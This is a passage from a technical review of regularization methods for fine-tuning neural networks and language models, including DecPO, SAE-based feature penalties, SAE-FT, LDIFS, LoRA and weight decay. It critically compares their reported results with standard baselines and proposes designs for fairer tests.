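Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. The model being trained gives a reply the probability π, and a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training, gives it π_ref. The function σ turns the reward margin m into a number between 0 and 1. The margin grows as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, and β sets its scale.

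The loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, from 0.127 at m = 2 to 0.007 at m = 5. If the data contain only one judgement for each pair, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the margin without limit. With few examples, the model may widen it by relying on shortcuts, which are features that happen to distinguish the preferred replies in the training data but are unrelated to why people preferred them. Yan and colleagues argue that decorrelation counters this by encouraging the model to use more varied features. Their combined method, DecPO, minimizes L_DPO + 0.0001 × L_dec and applies the penalty at a single layer.

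They tested it on three datasets, which cover avoiding toxic text, reframing negative thoughts and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply met the criteria, and the table gives the percentage that did. It includes results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains directly on example replies, and for DPO with an L1 penalty, the usual way to encourage sparse activations.

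| Model | Dataset | SFT | DPO | DPO with L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | Toxicity | 26.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 7B base | Reframing | 31.7 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 7B base | Sycophancy | 20.0 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Toxicity | 24.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Reframing | 67.2 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Sycophancy | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
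| Llama 3 8B instruct | Toxicity | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | Reframing | 72.5 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat plain DPO in all nine cases, by an average of 7.5 points. The L1 penalty helped in five cases and hurt in four, with an average gain of only 0.6 points. The L1 penalty is the more direct way to keep few features active at once, so the results favor decorrelation over sparsity. (Yan and colleagues write that L1 was worse than DecPO in every case, but on toxicity with Llama 3 it was one point better.)

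Some of these differences may rest on a handful of replies. The sycophancy scores for the Llama 2 base model and for Llama 3 are all multiples of 1/45, which would fit a test set of 45 prompts. DecPO's improvement from 11.1% to 22.2% would then mean five more acceptable replies. DecPO also adds a setting to tune, the layer where the penalty applies, and performance depended heavily on it. Middle layers worked best for toxicity and very early ones for reframing. The toxicity scores measure more than safety, because the criteria also covered continuing the text and avoiding excessive hedging, and the chat models often began with an apology and a refusal.

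### Whether decorrelation reduces overfitting

Yan and colleagues claim that their penalty slows overfitting. In Llama 2, feature decorrelation rose quickly during DPO training on the toxicity data and then fell, and they interpret the fall as overfitting. With DecPO, decorrelation fell more slowly. But DecPO penalizes correlated features directly, so this result mainly shows that the penalty kept features less correlated.

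The sycophancy results for the Llama 2 base model are more relevant. DPO scored 11.1%, well below SFT's 20.0%, and Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting on a small dataset. DecPO closed the gap. Overfitting is plausible, but DPO can score below SFT for other reasons, and confirming overfitting would require comparing results on the training pairs with results on new ones.

Yan and colleagues do report one such comparison. DecPO's reward margin was larger than DPO's on both the training and evaluation data throughout training. A regularizer should instead loosen the fit to the training data, and by their own account, DPO overfits by making the training margin too large. A penalty that enlarges this margin may help the model learn the preferences faster or better, but it doesn't appear to limit how closely the model fits the training pairs.

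### Keeping a classifier off unintended features

*Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses features that an SAE has already separated, rather than making features more or less monosemantic. The aim is for a text classifier to ignore features that should not affect its decisions, such as the hospital's name in a medical diagnosis. The classifier is a logistic regression on the vector from the middle layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the language model stays frozen, as in linear probing.

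Their SAE has 65,536 features, of which 20 are active at a time. They trained it on 711,000 user queries, then on the texts for each task. In this second stage, features that had never been active on the task's texts learned to reconstruct whatever the others missed. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini then summarized the ten pieces of text that activated it most. They used an automated process to rate each feature's relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", based on written guidelines for each task. They counted a feature as unintended if it had a clear meaning and a rating below "Yes".

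The method uses this list in two ways. Let W₋ be the matrix whose columns are the directions of the unintended features. For each text, the method first removes these features from the vector x:

x₊ = x − ReLU(xW₋)W₋ᵀ

It then trains the classifier's weights θ on x₊ with the loss

L = L_CE + β‖θW₋‖₁

The penalty is the sum of the absolute overlaps between θ and each unintended direction. Wu and colleagues use a classifier that recommends jobs to show why it is needed. Deleting an applicant's gender doesn't stop the classifier from inferring it from a name like Alice. If the direction for the name overlaps with the direction for gender, the penalty also applies to a classifier that relies on the name.

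For two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and tested on other datasets. One of these tasks was to detect the toxic queries among 2,853 queries from real users, and the other was to predict which of two replies people preferred. The third task was to diagnose disease from 529 conversations between patients and doctors, split into training and test sets. The table gives accuracy for predicting preferred replies and the F1 score for the other two tasks, averaged over six runs.

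| Method | Toxic queries | Preferred replies | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 40.8 | 67.3 | 61.9 |
| Early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Dropout | 41.4 | 69.1 | 64.7 |
| Weight penalty | 42.7 | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Label smoothing | 40.4 | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| Spectral regularization | 44.8 | 71.5 | 64.2 |
| SAE method, removal only | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| SAE method, no task-specific SAE training | 49.5 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
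| Full SAE method | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

The full method beat the best ordinary regularizer by 5.6 points on toxic queries, 1.0 on preferred replies and 3.0 on diagnosis. The large gain on toxic queries probably doesn't come from reducing overfitting in the usual sense, because early stopping, which limits overfitting directly, added only 0.2 points. The difficulty seems to come from moving to a different collection of conversations, where shortcuts that worked in the first may fail. The experiment therefore tests shortcut learning more than memorization.

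Diagnosis is closer to the overfitting problem because the dataset is small and the training and test conversations come from the same platform, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The full method's scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across runs, so its 3.0-point lead over label smoothing could easily be due to chance.

### Removal compared with a penalty

Removing the unintended features without penalizing the weights scored no better than early stopping on toxic queries and 1.5 points worse on preferred replies, so nearly all the benefit on these tasks came from the penalty.

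The removal formula may explain part of this. It subtracts each unintended feature separately, which works only if the directions don't overlap, and some overlap is unavoidable among 65,536 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. If two unintended features point the same way, the formula subtracts their shared component twice and leaves a copy with the opposite sign. The classifier can still use that copy by reversing the sign of its weights.

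If the penalty covers several thousand features spread over the whole space, any large θ will overlap with many of them, so the penalty will partly act as an ordinary limit on the size of the weights. Penalizing the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much the choice of features matters.

The baseline penalties may also have been too weak or too strong. Spectral regularization penalizes the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a logistic regression with a single weight vector, that factor is the vector's length, which the ordinary weight penalty also limits. Yet the two baselines differ by 2.1 points on toxic queries and 2.3 on preferred replies, presumably because of how Wu and colleagues set the strength of each penalty. On preferred replies, this difference is larger than the SAE method's 1.0-point lead. On toxic queries, it is less than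 half of the method's 5.6-point lead, so knowing which features to avoid probably did help there.

The knowledge of which features are irrelevant comes from outside the training set. An ordinary regularizer has no way to identify a hospital's name as irrelevant to a diagnosis, but a language model with written guidelines can label it that way. Single-meaning features make this possible because no one could sensibly accept or reject a feature that responds to both hospitals and symptoms. The benefit comes from selecting features, not from sparsity itself.

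*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, gives SAE features directly to a classifier without this selection and reports F1 scores above 0.8. *sae regularization produces more interpretable models* adds a regularization term while training the language model, but to make the model easier to interpret rather than to prevent overfitting.

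Selection can also guide the fine-tuning of the language model itself. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes chosen concept directions during training. It addresses unwanted generalization from narrow data, which differs from overfitting because a model may do well on new examples of its task and still carry unwanted behavior over to other subjects.

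### Errors in the list of features

Any method that selects features depends on the SAE having found the right ones. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that SAEs remain prone to feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. A feature for female applicants might activate on "she" and "her" but not on "Alice", because another feature already represents that name. Someone reading only the texts that activate the general feature would not see that "Alice" is missing. If the rating process accepted the "Alice" feature as relevant, the classifier could still learn gender from it, with a penalty that depends on how much the two features' directions overlap.

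*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* also reports that probes on SAE features generalize substantially worse to unfamiliar data than probes on the raw activations. To address both problems, it proposes replacing selected tokens with a placeholder before the language model processes the text, then training the SAE on the resulting activations. The masking is meant to prevent features from depending on words that merely tend to occur together.

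The list of unintended features may also differ between SAEs, since Jedryszek and Crook found that few features recur exactly when training starts from different random weights. Wu and colleagues' penalty could tolerate some of this variation because it depends on directions rather than exact matches. Repeating the toxic-query experiment with several independently trained SAEs would show how much variation the penalty tolerates.

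## Comparison with standard regularizers

Wu and colleagues compared their feature-level penalty with five standard regularizers. Few other experiments in this field make this comparison, so it is often unclear whether a method that targets features works better than a more familiar one that needs less compute.

### What each method limits

In the table below, θ stands for the model's weights, θ₀ for the pretrained weights and θᶠᵗ for the fine-tuned ones. The learning rate is γ, the number of classes is K, and p_y is the probability the model assigns to the training label.

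| Method | What it limits | Rule or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Size of the weights | θ ← (1 − γλ)θ at each step |
| L2-SP | Distance from the pretrained weights | λ‖θ − θ₀‖² |
| Dropout | Reliance on any one activation | Set each activation to zero with probability q, otherwise multiply it by 1/(1 − q) |
| Early stopping | Training time | Keep the weights with the best validation score |
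| Label smoothing | Confidence in the labels | Target of 1 − ε + ε/K for the labelled class, ε/K for the others |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | Influence of improbable labels | a L_CE + b(1 − p_y) |
| L2 on features | Change in the feature vector | λ‖Δr‖² |
| WiSE-FT | Distance from the pretrained weights, after training | θ = (1 − m)θ₀ + mθᶠᵗ |

In fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the weights toward zero and therefore away from their pretrained values. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model to stop using some of the rules it has learned, then checks with a linear probe whether the model still represents them. The probe's accuracy fell earlier with stronger weight decay. The pull toward zero can be large even at common settings. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and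 fell gradually. Over ten epochs of ImageNet in batches of 32, this would shrink every weight by about 18% if nothing opposed it. Normalization layers cancel part of this uniform shrinkage, so the model's outputs would change less than the weights.

L2-SP avoids the problem by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights, and early stopping has almost the same effect. In a linear model with squared error, t steps of gradient descent from θ₀ with step size γ make a fraction 1 − (1 − γs)ᵗ of the full change along a given direction, where s measures how strongly the data vary along it. A penalty of strength λ on the distance from θ₀ allows a fraction s/(s + λ), up to the scaling of λ. If γt = 10 and λ = 0.1, both methods make over 90% of the change where s = 1 and only 9 to 10% of it where s = 0.01. In the theory of Xue and colleagues, contrastive features have a few strong directions that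 match the true classes. Both methods should therefore learn the true classes well before they fit many wrong labels.

Dropout also resembles a weight penalty. In a linear model with squared error, it adds, on average, q/(1 − q) × Σ w_j²x_j² to the loss, where q is the dropout rate, x_j is a feature's value and w_j is its weight. A penalty on squared weights spreads the weight over features that carry the same information, so dropout favors redundancy, whereas single-meaning features are supposed to keep each concept in one feature. *ALLoRA* (2024) points out that the equivalence to a penalty holds only on average over many random draws, and questions the value of dropout in short fine-tuning runs. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) applies dropout to LoRA's two matrices and describes the result as sparsity, but the zeros are random and give no feature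 a particular meaning.

Symmetric label noise acts on average like label smoothing. With noise rate η and K classes, the average target for an image is 1 − η for its true class and η/(K − 1) for each other class, which is the same as label smoothing with ε = ηK/(K − 1). For 10% noise over 100 classes, ε ≈ 0.10. This smoothing effect may be why the non-negative features did better on CIFAR-100 with 10% noise than with clean labels.

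Symmetric cross-entropy limits how strongly training pushes the model to fit a label to which it assigns a low probability, p_y. If p_y is 0.001, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the labelled class's score has magnitude 1 − p_y, or 0.999. Symmetric cross-entropy adds the term 1 − p_y, whose gradient has magnitude p_y(1 − p_y), or about 0.001. Under symmetric label noise with rate η and K classes, the average of this term is its value for the true label times 1 − ηK/(K − 1), plus a constant. Noise therefore weakens the term without changing which predictions minimize it.

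Most of these methods treat all directions in feature space the same, whatever they mean, because rotating the final feature vectors and the classifier together changes neither the sum of squared weights nor distances. Dropout depends on the choice of coordinates but treats them all alike. Non-negative fine-tuning instead constrains the network's own coordinates, and SAE-FT constrains the entries of a learned dictionary. If keeping features single-meaning reduces overfitting, a constraint along meaningful directions should reduce it more than an equally strong one that doesn't depend on direction.

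### Keeping features close to their pretrained values

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed a penalty on feature change that needs no dictionary. Their method, LDIFS, adds

λ × (1/N) Σ ‖Φ(x_i) − Φ₀(x_i)‖²

to the cross-entropy. Φ(x_i) joins the vectors from several layers of the model for image x_i, and Φ₀(x_i) does the same for the pretrained model. They reasoned that two sets of weights can be far apart and still produce similar outputs, so the distance between features should be a better guide to what a model has retained.

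They fine-tuned a CLIP model on each of ten datasets, then trained linear classifiers on its features for the other datasets. The table gives accuracy on the fine-tuning task, followed by the average change in accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, relative to pretrained CLIP. All runs started from a trained linear classifier.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Ordinary | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
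| Textures | 72.18 / −1.76 | 74.63 / +0.01 | 75.27 / +0.53 |
| Satellite images | 98.87 / −3.75 | 98.20 / −0.85 | 98.22 / +1.32 |
| Traffic signs | 98.53 / −0.94 | 95.00 / +1.18 | 97.81 / +1.27 |
| House numbers | 97.50 / −8.73 | 96.54 / −2.11 | 96.95 / −0.29 |
| ImageNet | 82.12 / −0.87 | 80.78 / −0.10 | 82.21 / +0.35 |

LDIFS largely prevented the loss of performance on other tasks, and it reduced accuracy on the fine-tuning task less than L2-SP did. These results are mostly about forgetting, but the textures dataset also bears on overfitting because it has only 40 training images per class. On that dataset, LDIFS beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.1 points, but by only 1.0 point when the classifier started from CLIP's text vectors in both methods. The choice of starting classifier alone changed the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by 5.0 points, so the benefit of LDIFS on small datasets remains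 uncertain.

### SAE-FT compared with L1, L2 and PCA penalties

Morelli and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a feature-level method and plain alternatives. Their L2 penalty, λ‖Δr‖², is similar to LDIFS but applies only to the final image vector. Their L1 penalty, λ Σ|Δr_i|, pushes most coordinates of that vector to stay unchanged.

The third alternative uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 16 directions along which the pretrained image vectors vary most. If V is the matrix with these directions as columns and Δs = VᵀΔr, the penalty is

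λ_resid ‖Δr − VΔs‖² + λ_sparse ‖Δs‖₁

The PCA regularizer discourages all change outside its 16 directions and, more mildly, change along them. The number of directions matches the 16 features that the SAE activates for each image, but PCA uses the same directions for every image and is not designed to align them with concepts.

The table shows accuracy in percent after fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The last row averages the four shifted tests.

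| Test | L1 | L2 | PCA | SAE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.2 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.2 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.0 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Average of shifted tests | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59.1% on the shifted tests. The L2 penalty raised that by 5.4 points and SAE-FT by 5.5, so nearly all the benefit came from limiting how far the image vectors moved in any direction.

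The remaining 0.1 points could easily come from tuning. When Morelli and colleagues varied the strength of SAE-FT, its average ranged from 64.3% to 64.7%, and the averages for all three simpler penalties fall within that range. They report results for six strengths, five SAE designs and three SAE-based penalties, but for only one version of each simpler penalty. They also don't report how much the L1, L2 and PCA results vary between runs.

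On other tasks, they compared SAE-FT with L2 alone. The table also includes WiSE-FT, Wortsman and colleagues' method of averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. For iWildCam (wildlife photographs) and FMoW (satellite images), it shows WiSE-FT with the best mixing weight, m. Scores are F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for the rest. The shifted FMoW test uses accuracy on the worst-performing group.

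| Test | Ordinary | WiSE-FT | L2 | SAE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, standard | 47.2 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 49.6 |
| iWildCam, new locations | 35.6 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 38.1 |
| FMoW, standard | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| FMoW, shifted | 40.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Textures | 77.82 | – | 78.99 | 79.20 |
| Transfer to four datasets | 83.1 | 86.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

SAE-FT and L2 tie on FMoW and on average transfer. SAE-FT's lead on textures is tiny, amounting to four images if the test set has 1,880. Mukhoti and colleagues give that size for this dataset, and all three texture scores are consistent with it.

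The wildlife photographs are the only case where the SAE may have made a real difference. SAE-FT beat L2 by 1.5 points on the standard test and by 3.4 on new locations. SAE-FT's scores varied between runs by 0.2 points on the standard test and 1.6 on new locations, so the smaller lead is more secure. Pretrained CLIP does badly on these photographs, so a good model may need to move its image vectors a long way. The L2 penalty discourages any large move, while SAE-FT allows large changes to features that are already active. However, a weaker L2 penalty would also allow larger moves, and Morelli and colleagues do not say whether they tuned its strength separately for this task. WiSE-FT's results also fit the explanation that staying close to CLIP is a handicap on these photographs. It averaged 64.4% on the shifted ImageNet tests, almost as high as SAE-FT, but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning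 on the wildlife photographs.

The two penalties differ more in how they affect features. After fine-tuning, 67% of the active SAE features were the same as before with L2, and 78% with SAE-FT. SAE-FT's features also pointed more towards the correct class, with an average cosine similarity of 0.086 against 0.071 for L2. Yet the two models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet and its shifted versions, which suggests that accuracy there depends little on which individual features are kept.

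Morelli and colleagues call the gains over a direct penalty on drift "marginal" and recommend SAE-FT for its finer control and interpretability. Their examples show which features gained or lost strength in particular images, while an L2 penalty offers no such way to track or control individual features. They do not test this control, for example by blocking a feature that a user has chosen. For accuracy alone, L2 is the simpler choice because it takes about the same time per training step as SAE-FT and doesn't require users to train or tune a dictionary.

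Neither penalty clearly reduces overfitting on ImageNet itself. L2 beat ordinary fine-tuning there by 1.5 points, but Morelli and colleagues took the ordinary fine-tuning result from another paper. Mukhoti and colleagues tested the same size of CLIP model and found that ordinary fine-tuning and LDIFS both reached 85.2% when they started from CLIP's text vectors.

### Missing baselines under label noise

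Zhang and colleagues compared non-negative fine-tuning only with plain cross-entropy. The appendix of the published paper adds one standard method for noisy labels, symmetric cross-entropy, but only for linear classifiers on frozen features. At 95% label noise on ImageNet-100, symmetric cross-entropy and sparse features each raised accuracy, and together they raised it further. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without numbers.

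Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are "orthogonal". But the benefits of two regularizers can add up even if they work the same way, as long as neither is strong enough alone. At 95% label noise, more regularization is very likely to help, since by the earlier estimate the roughly 1,300 images per class would be only about as useful as two correctly labelled ones. A better test would be to tune the robust loss first and then check whether sparse features still help.

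Early stopping is the most important missing baseline for fine-tuning. When a run starts from a trained linear classifier, as in the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, early stopping can restore that starting point if fine-tuning makes the validation score worse. It should therefore do at least about as well as the frozen network. On ImageNet-100, matching the frozen network would narrow the advantage of the non-negative loss from 4.9 points to 2.7 at 60% label noise, and would beat it by about 6 points at 90%. Stopping partway through might do better still, since networks with contrastive pretraining take a long time to fit wrong labels.

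Early stopping doesn't even need correct validation labels. Under symmetric noise, the expected accuracy on noisy validation labels is

true accuracy × (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) + η/(K − 1)

so the model with the highest true accuracy also has the highest expected noisy accuracy. At 90% noise, differences between models shrink to one eleventh of their true size, so a reliable choice would take many validation images. At 30%, about 70% of each difference remains.

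The small-sample experiments lack baselines for weight decay, label smoothing and a penalty on feature change, each with its strength tuned for the sample. Zhang and colleagues say only that they followed the default settings for fine-tuning. Those defaults may suit the full training set better than a tenth of it, where the non-negative loss produced its largest gain.

### LoRA, dropout and weight decay in language models

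LoRA acts as a regularizer because it allows only low-rank changes to the weights. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, weight decay and dropout on Llama 2 7B. They trained the model on about 110,000 programming problems, then measured its programming ability and how much it had forgotten about language and common sense.

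LoRA with a rank of 256 learned to program as well as full fine-tuning did, solving 49.8% of test problems compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning, and it forgot less. With the more usual rank of 16, it forgot even less but solved only 35.8% after four epochs. Dropout in the attention layers made no clear difference to learning or forgetting. Weight decay also made no clear difference in short runs, but it made the model worse in runs of 8 and 16 epochs.

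Biderman and colleagues tried only two weight decay strengths, 0.00005 and 0.0001, so their results do not prove that weight decay is a poor regularizer. Under the rule in the table above, these values would have shrunk the weights by less than 1% over 16 epochs, even with one training step per example. The harm in long runs suggests that their software applied the decay without multiplying it by the learning rate, which would make it far stronger. The strength of the penalty can therefore differ greatly between studies that report the same value.

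LoRA's advantage also depends on the task. In mathematics, LoRA with a rank of 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting better. Accuracy peaked after four epochs with full fine-tuning and after eight with LoRA, so LoRA may delay overfitting. LoRA's best score was slightly lower, at 63.4% against 64.2%.

These results make a well-configured LoRA a strong baseline for MonoLoRA. Biderman and colleagues recommend adapting all the matrices in each layer, setting α to twice the rank and trying several learning rates. Zhang and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, set α to half the rank, used dropout of 0.1 and report a single learning rate. The recommendations come from harder tasks than SST-2's film reviews, so Zhang and colleagues' set-up may have been good enough. But their paper compares MonoLoRA with only one version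 of LoRA and doesn't include versions with weaker or stronger regularization.

Recent work on pretraining shows that tuning an ordinary regularizer can greatly change the result of a comparison. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words, outperform ordinary next-word models when training text is scarce. Those studies used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applied much stronger weight decay to both, and the advantage disappeared. The next-word model reached a validation loss of 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48 (lower is better).

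Weight decay seems to matter most when training repeats the same data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that weight decay brought no benefit in a single pass through 96 billion tokens. Removing it severely damaged the next-word model when training made 96 passes through one billion tokens. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs, as in MonoLoRA's 20 epochs on 5,000 sentences, is closer to the repeated-data case.

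Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with larger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning. The larger weight decay also reduced overfitting to the pretraining data and made the models' representations easier to separate with a linear classifier. An ordinary penalty on weights can thus improve features without constraining their meaning.

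### Design of a fair test

A fair test would start every method from the same pretrained network and use the same architecture. It should compare the non-negative loss to ordinary fine-tuning with early stopping, a classifier on frozen features and the other methods in the table at the start of this section. Each method should get the same number of trial runs, perhaps 20, to tune its learning rate and regularization strength. The non-negative loss has no strength to set, so all its trials could go to the learning rate and the number of epochs. Researchers should choose the settings on validation data and use the test set only once.

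Comparisons with standard regularizers should also hold the degree of fit equal. On a tenth of ImageNet-100, the non-negative network had 83.6% training accuracy and 52.9% validation accuracy, while the ordinary one fitted the training images more closely. We need to know how well the ordinary network does on validation images when early stopping or weight decay holds its training accuracy to 83.6%. If it also reaches about 53%, the ReLU is just another regularizer. With noisy labels, the quantity to hold equal would be the share of wrong labels that the network reproduces.

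For SAE-FT and MonoLoRA, researchers should match the size of the change, such as the average of ‖Δr‖². A model that changes less will forget less, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so a method has to preserve more than others for the same amount of learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) shows how to present such a comparison by varying the strength of each method and plotting accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the old ones, averaged over three runs. A method is better if its whole curve lies above the others, which cannot be judged from a single well-chosen setting.

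The number of runs should depend on the size of the gap. SAE-FT's lead of 0.1 points on the shifted ImageNet tests is about as large as its variation between runs. Detecting such a lead with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 17 runs of each method. At 18 hours per run, that is roughly 600 hours on one processor for a difference of little practical value. Detecting the 3.4-point lead on wildlife photographs would take only about five runs of each method if L2 varies as much as SAE-FT does, so the wildlife task is a much better place to look for an advantage of SAE features.

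None of this would separate the effect of single meaning from that of sparsity, which requires a control with equally sparse features that have mixed meanings. One way to build the control is to take a network with non-negative pretraining, pair its features at random, and replace each pair of values with their sum and difference, both divided by √2. Separate features for fur and metal, if paired, would become one feature for either and another for the contrast between them. The mixing is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it loses no information. During fine-tuning, only the K largest positive values would reach the classifier in both the original and the mixed version.

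Researchers would have to measure semantic consistency again after fine-tuning, because the network might learn to undo the mixing. They could run a similar control on SAE-FT by combining its dictionary entries in pairs and retuning the penalties. If the mixed features protected against overfitting as well as the originals did, sparsity would be enough to explain the benefit. If they protected less at the same training accuracy, that would be direct evidence that single-meaning features help prevent overfitting.
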